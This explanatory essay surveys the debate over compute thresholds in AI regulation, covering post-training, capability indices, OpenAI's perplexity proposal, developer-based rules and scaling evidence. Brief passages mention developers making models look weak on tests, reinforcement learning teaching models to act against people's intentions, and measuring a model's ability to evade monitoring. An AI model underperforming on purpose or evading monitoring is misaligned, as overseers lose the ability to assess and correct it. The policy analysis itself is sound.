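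By 2025 that doubt was harder to sustain. Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1's much heavier post-training and an experiment in which about 2% more training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. They wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and recommended counting post-training by default. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and computation during use have become more important.

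Continuous training causes a different problem, because there is no single moment at which the provider commits to crossing the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider notify the regulator when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period. Splitting training into stages can also hide how much compute a model used. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that trains a model and then fine-tunes it, using less compute than the threshold each time but more in total. Counting cumulative compute, as the EU and California do, closes this loophole when one developer does both the training and the fine-tuning.

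Erben and colleagues leave out computation during use because it happens after the developer has finished training the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to computation during use. It concludes that compute thresholds are a useful pre-screen but do not govern what happens after training. Supporters of the filter could accept that conclusion, but it means the filter needs other rules alongside it.

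### What would defeat the argument

Erben and colleagues write that it would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely" if companies could keep the same base models and make them much more capable with post-training that uses little compute. Suppose a developer greatly improved Llama 3.1 405B by adding 2% to its training compute. The total would rise from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and almost any threshold that covered the new version would also cover the old one. Lowering the threshold would bring in many weaker models without separating the two versions.

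They describe a second danger as more pressing but less fundamental. If algorithms improved faster than training compute grew, new frontier models could need less compute than older, weaker ones. Regulators could then lower the threshold, but might have to add a condition, such as a model's development date, to avoid covering obsolete models.

In 2025 Erben and colleagues saw no sign of the first development, and pointed to the continuing growth in training compute. That growth is weak evidence, because total training compute can grow even if most of the new capability comes from a final stage that uses little of it. A more informative test would compare how much each stage improves a model with how much compute that stage uses.

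The philosopher Toby Ord has examined both parts of this condition. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he argues that companies made little progress in scaling up pre-training after GPT-4. They instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to pre-trained models, which produced dramatic gains in reasoning in OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. That resembles the unchanged base model in the failure scenario. But further gains of this kind may require much more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used test results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more computation during use. The early gains were feasible because companies had started with very little compute for reinforcement learning.

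If post-training comes to use a lot of compute, a threshold that counts it can still pick out the most advanced models, while the pre-training count that Heim and Koessler first recommended would leave that compute out. Total training compute seems to have kept growing. Sacks's figure of 10^27 operations for the leading models is about fifty times the estimate that Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues used for GPT-4. Ord, however, expects most further gains from post-training to require models to produce much longer chains of reasoning each time someone uses them, and a training-compute threshold does not count those operations.

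## The case that a fixed compute number is a poor guide to risk

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a worse guide to the harm it might cause. In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the language model developer Cohere, made the best-known version of this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, draws on her paper to make the same argument.

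Cohere had a commercial stake in the debate, although it is hard to say whether that stake favored compute thresholds or opposed them. Two of the small models that Hooker presents as successes, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's. But a compute threshold usually exempts companies that build small models, and her alternatives might not.

Some of Hooker's claims are objections to using training compute at all. Others are objections only to fixing one number in law, and legislators could address those by revising the number.

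### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Her main evidence is that small new models often beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average score of the best model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits cleaner data and better training methods for much of the improvement.

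These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they use parameter counts, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. Falcon 180B has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute, 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP against 7.2 × 10^23. The leaderboard trend has the same weakness, since developers can keep a model at 13 billion parameters and still use more compute by training it on more text. Even Falcon was below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the fact that smaller models outperformed it does not show that the threshold misclassified any of them.

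The best models of each generation can still come from the largest training runs even when a small new model beats a large old one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article, argues that frontier language models had consistently used the most training compute. A compute threshold can filter for new dangers as long as that pattern holds.

This reply doesn't refute Hooker's claim about change over time. Heim and Koessler agree with her that, as methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become able to do what only models above it could do before. They disagree about how suddenly the relationship between compute and risk could break down. Hooker thinks a new architecture could make any existing threshold irrelevant, and cites the effect of convolutional networks on image recognition in 2012 and of transformers on language a few years later. Heim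 and Koessler expected a gradual shift.

### Abilities that the count leaves out

Many improvements add little or nothing to a model's training compute. Hooker gives the example of retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before the model answers. Retrieval can supply the current knowledge that matters for cyberattacks or biology. A long context window lets a model take in a lot of text at once, so a user could paste in sensitive biological data that the model never saw in training.

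Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should base the threshold on finished products such as ChatGPT, which already include these improvements. Regulators could also set it about ten times lower to allow for techniques not yet invented. A tenfold buffer would cover only part of the 5-to-20-fold range of gains that both sides cite for existing techniques.

Heim and Koessler's better argument is that if developers can apply the same techniques to every model, the models with the most training compute should stay ahead, especially since some techniques work better on larger models. This is convincing for tools that anyone can attach to any model, but less convincing when one company puts far more effort than its rivals into improving a smaller model.

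Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have strengthened Hooker's argument since 2024. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major regulation of advanced AI is based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs, just as companies are turning to other sources. He doubts that the AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute" could cover reasoning models unless regulators interpreted it very broadly. The European Commission's guidelines later that year included the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not the compute a reasoning model uses to answer its users.

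Hooker also complained that the laws did not specify how to count compute. One question was whether the total for a mixture of experts should include every expert, and she recommended that it should. Counting active parameters already does this in effect, because different tokens go to different experts and the total is summed over all tokens. Systems that combine separately trained models are harder to count, because their combined training compute may cross the threshold even if no single model's does. The Commission has since answered many of her questions about counting, but the US states have not.

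Cohere expects developers to exploit such gaps by limiting training compute and using methods that don't count toward the threshold. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give companies another reason to find efficient methods. But companies already have a strong reason to save compute, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs millions of dollars. The extra incentive probably matters most to a developer whose next model would fall just above a threshold.

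### Risk depends on use

Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage. The same power may run a refrigerator or a lightbulb, or flow through a dangling live wire. Likewise, a language model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the same point about motors in a statement to a US Senate forum. He accepted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but argued that either could go into a dangerous medical device.

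The compute count also does not reflect whether a model has had safety training. In an example from Hooker, two models have identical training compute but only one has had safety training, so both fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

All of this is true, and supporters of thresholds agree with most of it. They reply that a filter need not measure risk, because the closer look that follows can cover safety training and other laws can deal with hospitals. Heim and Koessler, who name Hooker as an opponent, write that her paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They compare compute thresholds to ecological risk assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does.

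Without some filter, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer argues that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Even Cohere concedes in its primer that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit".

The filter argument has two limits. The first is that a filter needs dangerous models to be rare below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, explicitly requires that models developers can train below the threshold remain non-dangerous. Hooker's evidence about small models is directly relevant to that condition, though it does not show that any of those models was dangerous.

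The argument is also limited to laws that use compute as a filter to decide which models get a closer look. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "pause thresholds", above which training would stop, because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect unknown kinds of failure. Under such a rule, the compute figure alone would decide whether training stops, with no closer look to correct it. Hooker's objections apply in full to that use of compute, and even supporters of compute thresholds such as Koessler and colleagues reject it.

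### Why 10^25 or 10^26?

Hooker objects that no law includes a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. She argues that a threshold should ideally mark the scale at which scientists expect a particular danger to appear, but she found no consensus on what that scale is. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised, but those effects already occur in models far below either threshold.

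She doubts that researchers could find the right number. Scaling laws forecast a model's abilities much less reliably than its loss, and many are based on fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have changed irregularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that researchers still disagree about whether such forecasts are possible.

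Her clearest case is the separate threshold for biology models in the revoked US executive order. A model called xTrimoPGLM was trained with six times the limit of 10^23 operations without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. The limit applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half. Heim and Koessler, who generally defend compute thresholds, were unsure whether they make sense in biology, because specialised tools there need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on data quality.

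Officials did give a reason for the general thresholds, though not the one Hooker wanted. Cohere reports that the European Commission said the capabilities of models above 10^25 were "not yet well enough understood". State senator Scott Wiener defended 10^26 similarly when he sponsored SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's SB 53. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, he wrote that the number excluded many models that, based on the evidence at the time, lacked the ability to cause critical harm. Both thresholds were set roughly at the limit of experience with existing models. Hooker's point about poor forecasts does not refute this justification, because it does not depend on predicting what happens above the threshold.

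A fixed threshold does go out of date, however. In 2024, Hooker objected that no released model met the US threshold and that it was in danger of becoming "decorative". By David Sacks's figure, the leading models now exceed that threshold tenfold and the European one a hundredfold. If regulators now understand models of 10^25 FLOP well, the original reason for the threshold supports a higher number. If tests have shown that such models are dangerous, the old number may still be right, but legislators would have to state this new reason for it.

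Hooker also warns that the first numbers chosen tend to stay in use. She quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said the executive order's figure had huge "signaling power". The order's 10^26 threshold was only a placeholder, yet three states adopted it after the order was revoked.

### What Hooker would do instead

Hooker recommends that regulators rank models each year on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent, so that the threshold adjusts automatically. The index could combine compute with a general measure of quality and tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Regulators could rank specialised models separately from general-purpose ones, because a model that serves many languages needs more compute than one that serves a single language equally well.

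She cites existing rules that work this way. The US government adjusts one of its consumer-credit limits for inflation every year, and the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. By contrast, a fixed limit suits a measure like low birth weight, because the distribution of birth weights hardly changes from year to year.

A percentile threshold would not become outdated as a fixed number does, and it would give regulators a steady supply of models to learn from. But it depends heavily on which models are ranked. A top-5% rule would cover five models out of 100 but 500 out of 10,000, and anyone could raise the total by releasing small variants. It would also select the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or hundreds were dangerous. A developer could not know its model's rank until the model was finished and tested, which would be too late to protect the weights during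 training.

Her three other recommendations are easier to combine with existing laws, and supporters of a compute filter could accept them all. She wants governments to say which risks a threshold addresses, publish exact rules for counting compute, and invite technical reports from a range of experts before choosing a number.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some support them, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. It suggests that discussion among scientists could produce better designs, such as thresholds based on both compute and test results.

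Several later works draw on Hooker's or Cohere's criticisms but do not reject compute as a measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Cohere on how developers can improve models without more compute, but still considers compute a useful first measure. LawAI, a legal research group, argued in comments on California's draft policy report that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will become obsolete, so laws should make updates quick and easy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more critical, calling it problematic to assume that the EU's compute threshold separates riskier models from safer ones or will remain a useful boundary.

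Governor Gavin Newsom has also both questioned and accepted compute thresholds. When he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", referring to cost and computation. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposed lighter duties but used the same 10^26 threshold.

Hooker has since left Cohere and has a larger commercial stake in whether compute is a good guide to risk. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that her start-up, Adaption Labs, is trying to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining. One method keeps a collection of adapters, often small models trained separately on small datasets, and selects among them for each request. The main model's weights and training-compute total stay the same.

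## The case for triggers based on capability or on the developer

Critics who reject training compute as a trigger need another trigger for legal duties. Some would measure what a finished model can do, while others would regulate the company that builds it, whatever the size of its training runs. Their case became more concrete in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. If McCandlish's figures include everything the US state laws count, those models fall outside the laws' definition of a frontier model. David Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models would also be too high for most of the Claude family.

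### Measuring what a model can do

The AI Act already defines systemic-risk models by their "high-impact capabilities", but the EU lacks an agreed way to measure these directly. Its Joint Research Centre (JRC) released six outside studies on such questions in October 2025, including the one on compute by Erben and colleagues. Another, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, addresses the definition of these capabilities. A third offers a framework for treating a modified model as a new one when its behaviour changes. This approach would suit continually learning models better than the one-third rule does, because a little training can change behaviour a lot. The studies informed the Commission's guidelines, which still use compute to judge modifications.

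In the US, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to give a similar job to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write and update a definition of frontier models based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question.

One ready-made measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A single benchmark stops being useful within one to three years, once the best models answer almost everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to combine many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. Only differences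 between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

A very efficient model's score would reflect its abilities, however few operations its training took. But someone would have to test the model first, and Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models. Its results are less complete for models below about 10^25 FLOP, where an unexpectedly capable small model would be. An overall score would also miss specialised tools such as MegaSyn, since a model can do badly on general tests and still design toxic molecules.

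The scores are not very precise either. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, a 90% range of 133 to 138. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, so that range spans roughly four months of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the more basic objection that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do with IQ, so ten points need not be the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. This matters less for a legal trigger than for forecasting, because a regulator only needs to know which side of a line a model is on.

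A capability trigger set at a fixed score would cover cheaper models over time. In September 2024, o1-mini was at the frontier with a score of about 137. Eleven months later GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, scored about 139 in Epoch AI's results. If 137 marked a danger, a law should cover every model that reaches it, including those from small firms. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a compute threshold spares such firms automatically. Under a capability trigger, a start-up with an efficient method would have to pay for testing just to learn whether the law applied to it.

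Capability tests also come much later than the commitment of resources to pre-training, which is when Erben and colleagues want providers to give notice. And if a high score brings extra duties, developers have a reason to make their models look weak. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government track capabilities with a measure like the ECI, add private benchmarks that are harder to game, and let outside evaluators test models that companies use only internally.

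If a model keeps learning, a test score describes it only as it was on the day of the test. A regulator could repeat the tests every few months, which would work if the company updates one set of weights for everyone. Retesting would be much harder if the learning took place in stored memory, because testers would have to include the memory, and every customer's might be different.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes regulating AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, by how long they may act without human involvement, rather than by measuring their ability. In the simplest version, agents may take one more step once people know that sequences of a given length have very low risk. The rule would apply equally to efficient models and to agents that fine-tune themselves on their own successful plans, which blurs the line between training and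 inference. But it gives no warning before an agent is in use. Osogami objects to counting inference compute because one agent can store results for another to use later, but agents could get around his own rule in the same way, by dividing a long sequence of actions into short ones.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). Developers could measure perplexity earlier than they could run a capability test.

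Suppose a text continues with three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is then 1/16 and the perplexity is about 2.5. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second and is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws.

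Better prediction also allows better compression, so a computer could store those three tokens in about 6 bits with the first model and 4 with the second. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

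Perplexity has some of the advantages of compute as a trigger. Developers can forecast it with scaling laws and check it during pre-training, before they turn the model into a product. Measuring it also takes little compute. Running Llama 3.1 405B over 10 million tokens of test text would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than six hours on one H100 at the speed Meta achieved. Unlike compute, perplexity also reflects better pre-training methods. If a developer needs only a tenth of the operations to reach the same loss, a perplexity limit still applies at that loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

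The warning could still be short. Pachocki published results for 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the best current model's log-perplexity in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

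Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but says it takes no account of reinforcement learning. His evidence combines OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. The scores below appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses appear in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a post by the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026).

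| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | about 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | about 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | about 2.47 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | about 2.40 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Perplexity is therefore a good trigger for a model whose efficiency comes from pre-training, but a poor one when the efficiency comes from what the developer does afterwards.

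Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress the limit would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's ECI score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better perplexity. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to the leading closed models. A cap would also push companies towards methods it does not restrict. Kaplan considers that dangerous in itself, because reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed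 to some of its recent incidents.

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and no limit would apply to it. Auditors would notice that, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or a real improvement. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

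Comparisons between companies also need a correction, because developers split text into tokens differently. If another company's model splits the three-token text above into six tokens and gives the whole text the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicts the text equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by raising the perplexity to the power of the ratio between the token counts, which here gives 2^(6/3) = 4.

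Continual learning is a harder problem for this measure. A model could learn a new job after release while its base model's perplexity stayed the same, and notes in a stored memory would not affect perplexity at all. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers could measure overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring again as a model learns, but they would lose the early warning.

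### Regulating the company

Every trigger discussed so far requires someone to measure a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should instead cover large AI developers, which a law could identify by their size or research spending. They present this as an alternative to both positions in an older debate, regulating AI models and regulating only the uses of AI.

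A law could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's duties would be the same whether a new Claude model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train. The EU's count of training compute leaves out the experiments through which companies discover more efficient methods, but research spending includes them. So a company could not escape the law by spending heavily on a better method and then using it in a small final run.

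This approach also deals most simply with models that keep learning. Nobody has to decide when a training run ended or whether an updated model is a new one, because the company stays covered. The company's duties could extend to security and to models that only its own staff use. But the approach misses learning that happens outside covered companies. For example, a small firm could download open weights and keep training them, and neither its size nor its spending would bring it under the law.

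A research budget gives even earlier warning than a compute plan, because a company commits money before it designs a particular training run. But a law that relies on last year's accounts would miss a new laboratory in its first year. Revenue gives later warning than research spending, because a company can raise billions and build a powerful model before it sells anything. Research spending is easy to measure where audited accounts exist, although a conglomerate would have to separate its AI research from everything else. It could also try to relabel research as product engineering or move it to a partner, so the law would need rules on affiliates like those in SB 53.

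A spending test benefits small firms most because it exempts them whatever they build. That exemption is also the test's main weakness if methods keep improving. As computation also gets cheaper, a company spending well below the threshold could eventually build models that once only a very large company could build. A large company with only weak models would still have to comply.

Lifland and colleagues would regulate how companies use all their computing power. For example, auditors could require a company to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. This would restrain efficient training methods as well as large runs. It would work less well for a model that learns while serving customers, because the computation that improves the model would also count towards the 70%.

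A developer-based law must still define which developers it covers. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare for an industry body with legally binding rules would apply them to "all frontier AI developers" but leaves that term undefined. SB 53's revenue test does not provide the definition, because a company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer under that law, however much it earned or spent.

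## How well training compute predicts capability across architectures

Training compute predicts a language model's average performance across many tests fairly well, but its score on any single test much less reliably. Most of the evidence comes from transformers trained in similar ways. A legal threshold applies the same compute count to other architectures, specialised models and models that use unusual arithmetic, where the evidence is thinner and sometimes contradictory.

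### Average scores and single tasks

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen forecast benchmark results at ten times the compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks. Erben and colleagues cite this study as evidence that compute correlates weakly with aggregate performance and does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks.

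Lourie and colleagues reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls. They found that a simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks even show inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. This unpredictability complicates regulators' work, because they worry less about average performance than about particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

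Scores on established tests still rise with compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Below that level, most models barely beat random guessing. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, a tenfold increase adds about 17 points, though models vary much more around that trend. Denain had no compute estimates for many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, so these trends leave out some of the models that matter most to regulators.

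*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare capability with compute in three generations of Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, and capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope differs between generations. By the paper's estimates, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.41 units for the first Llama models, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart. Each slope comes from only four models, and the researchers could not explain why the Llama 3.1 slope was so low.

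A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, whereas models released within the same year may rank quite differently on different tests.

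### What compute explains in large samples

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how good a model with a given amount of pre-training compute can become after post-training. This is close to what a regulator wants to know when a developer announces a training run. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions. For each of six benchmarks, they used older models to fit a curve that 98% of models at any level of compute should score below, then checked it against newer models.

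On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but a two-point error can mean that twice as many models as expected beat the curve. According to the curves, the best attainable score at 10^24 FLOP is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

The mathematics curve kept rising. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on MATH, up from 3% at the start, but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six benchmarks to a few underlying factors, and only the main one rose clearly with compute. This fits Owen's result. Compute tracks something like general ability, while strengths in particular areas depend more on what a developer chooses to train for.

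*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models to separate the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. With release date and developer held constant, ten times more compute would raise a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 69%, after a correction for guessing. Compute explained only 32% of the variation among all the models, but it accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the earliest period and 88% in the latest.

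These figures are so far apart partly because of the sample. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models and have almost the same compute total, so compute cannot explain the differences between them. At the frontier, GPT-4.5 took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and a gap that large outweighs most other differences. The GPT-4.5 figure is an outside estimate, but compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues removed such estimates. When they added ten reasoning models they had left out, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

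Models trained with similar compute can differ widely in capability. Even after allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. That spread is much wider than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Compute therefore gives some confidence that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is more capable than one trained with 10^22, but it is a poor way to rank two models just on either side of a legal threshold.

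### State-space, hybrid and diffusion models

The capability a model gains from a given amount of training compute depends on its architecture. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) assumes that families of language models differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capability. Under this assumption, more compute always helps within a family, but 10^25 FLOP produces a different level of capability in each.

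The best way to compare how much capability different architectures gain from training compute is to train them on the same data with similar amounts of compute. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., NVIDIA, 2024) did this using models with 8 billion parameters and up to 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. It compared a transformer, which uses attention to draw on every earlier token, with state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text at a fixed size. The pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying information from earlier in the text or learning from examples in it. A hybrid that used attention in a small share of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

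A gain of that size is small compared with the differences Mertens and colleagues found among ordinary models, so a compute threshold could treat transformers and hybrids alike without much extra error. However, the experiment used about one-sixtieth of the compute set by the European threshold, and the advantage could grow or shrink at larger scales.

Diffusion language models differ more from ordinary ones, because they start with masked text and fill in the gaps over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Nie and colleagues, in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), found that these models improved with compute at about the same rate as ordinary ones but needed roughly 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. On that measure, a diffusion model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match an ordinary model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

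Comparing test scores gives a different result from comparing loss. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters released in 2025, performed roughly as well as Llama 3 8B on a range of tests after training on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama. However, the developers used different data, so this was not a matched comparison. The loss comparison is also imperfect, because researchers can usually calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss. The amount of training compute a diffusion model needs to match an autoregressive model like Llama is therefore still uncertain, possibly by a factor of ten or more.

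*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that models with the same pre-training loss have similar abilities, even if their architectures and tokenizers differ, as long as they learned from the same data. A company could use this finding to test a new architecture cheaply. It would be less useful to a regulator, because competing companies train on different data and seldom disclose it.

These comparisons all cover existing architectures. A new architecture could raise the best attainable score at a given level of compute, as transformers did when they replaced LSTMs, an older type of network. Zhang and colleagues' method would reveal the change only after more new models than expected had scored above the old curve.

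### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

In 2025, some very small networks did well on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that had been hard for language models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. The model solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version, more than several large reasoning models of the time.

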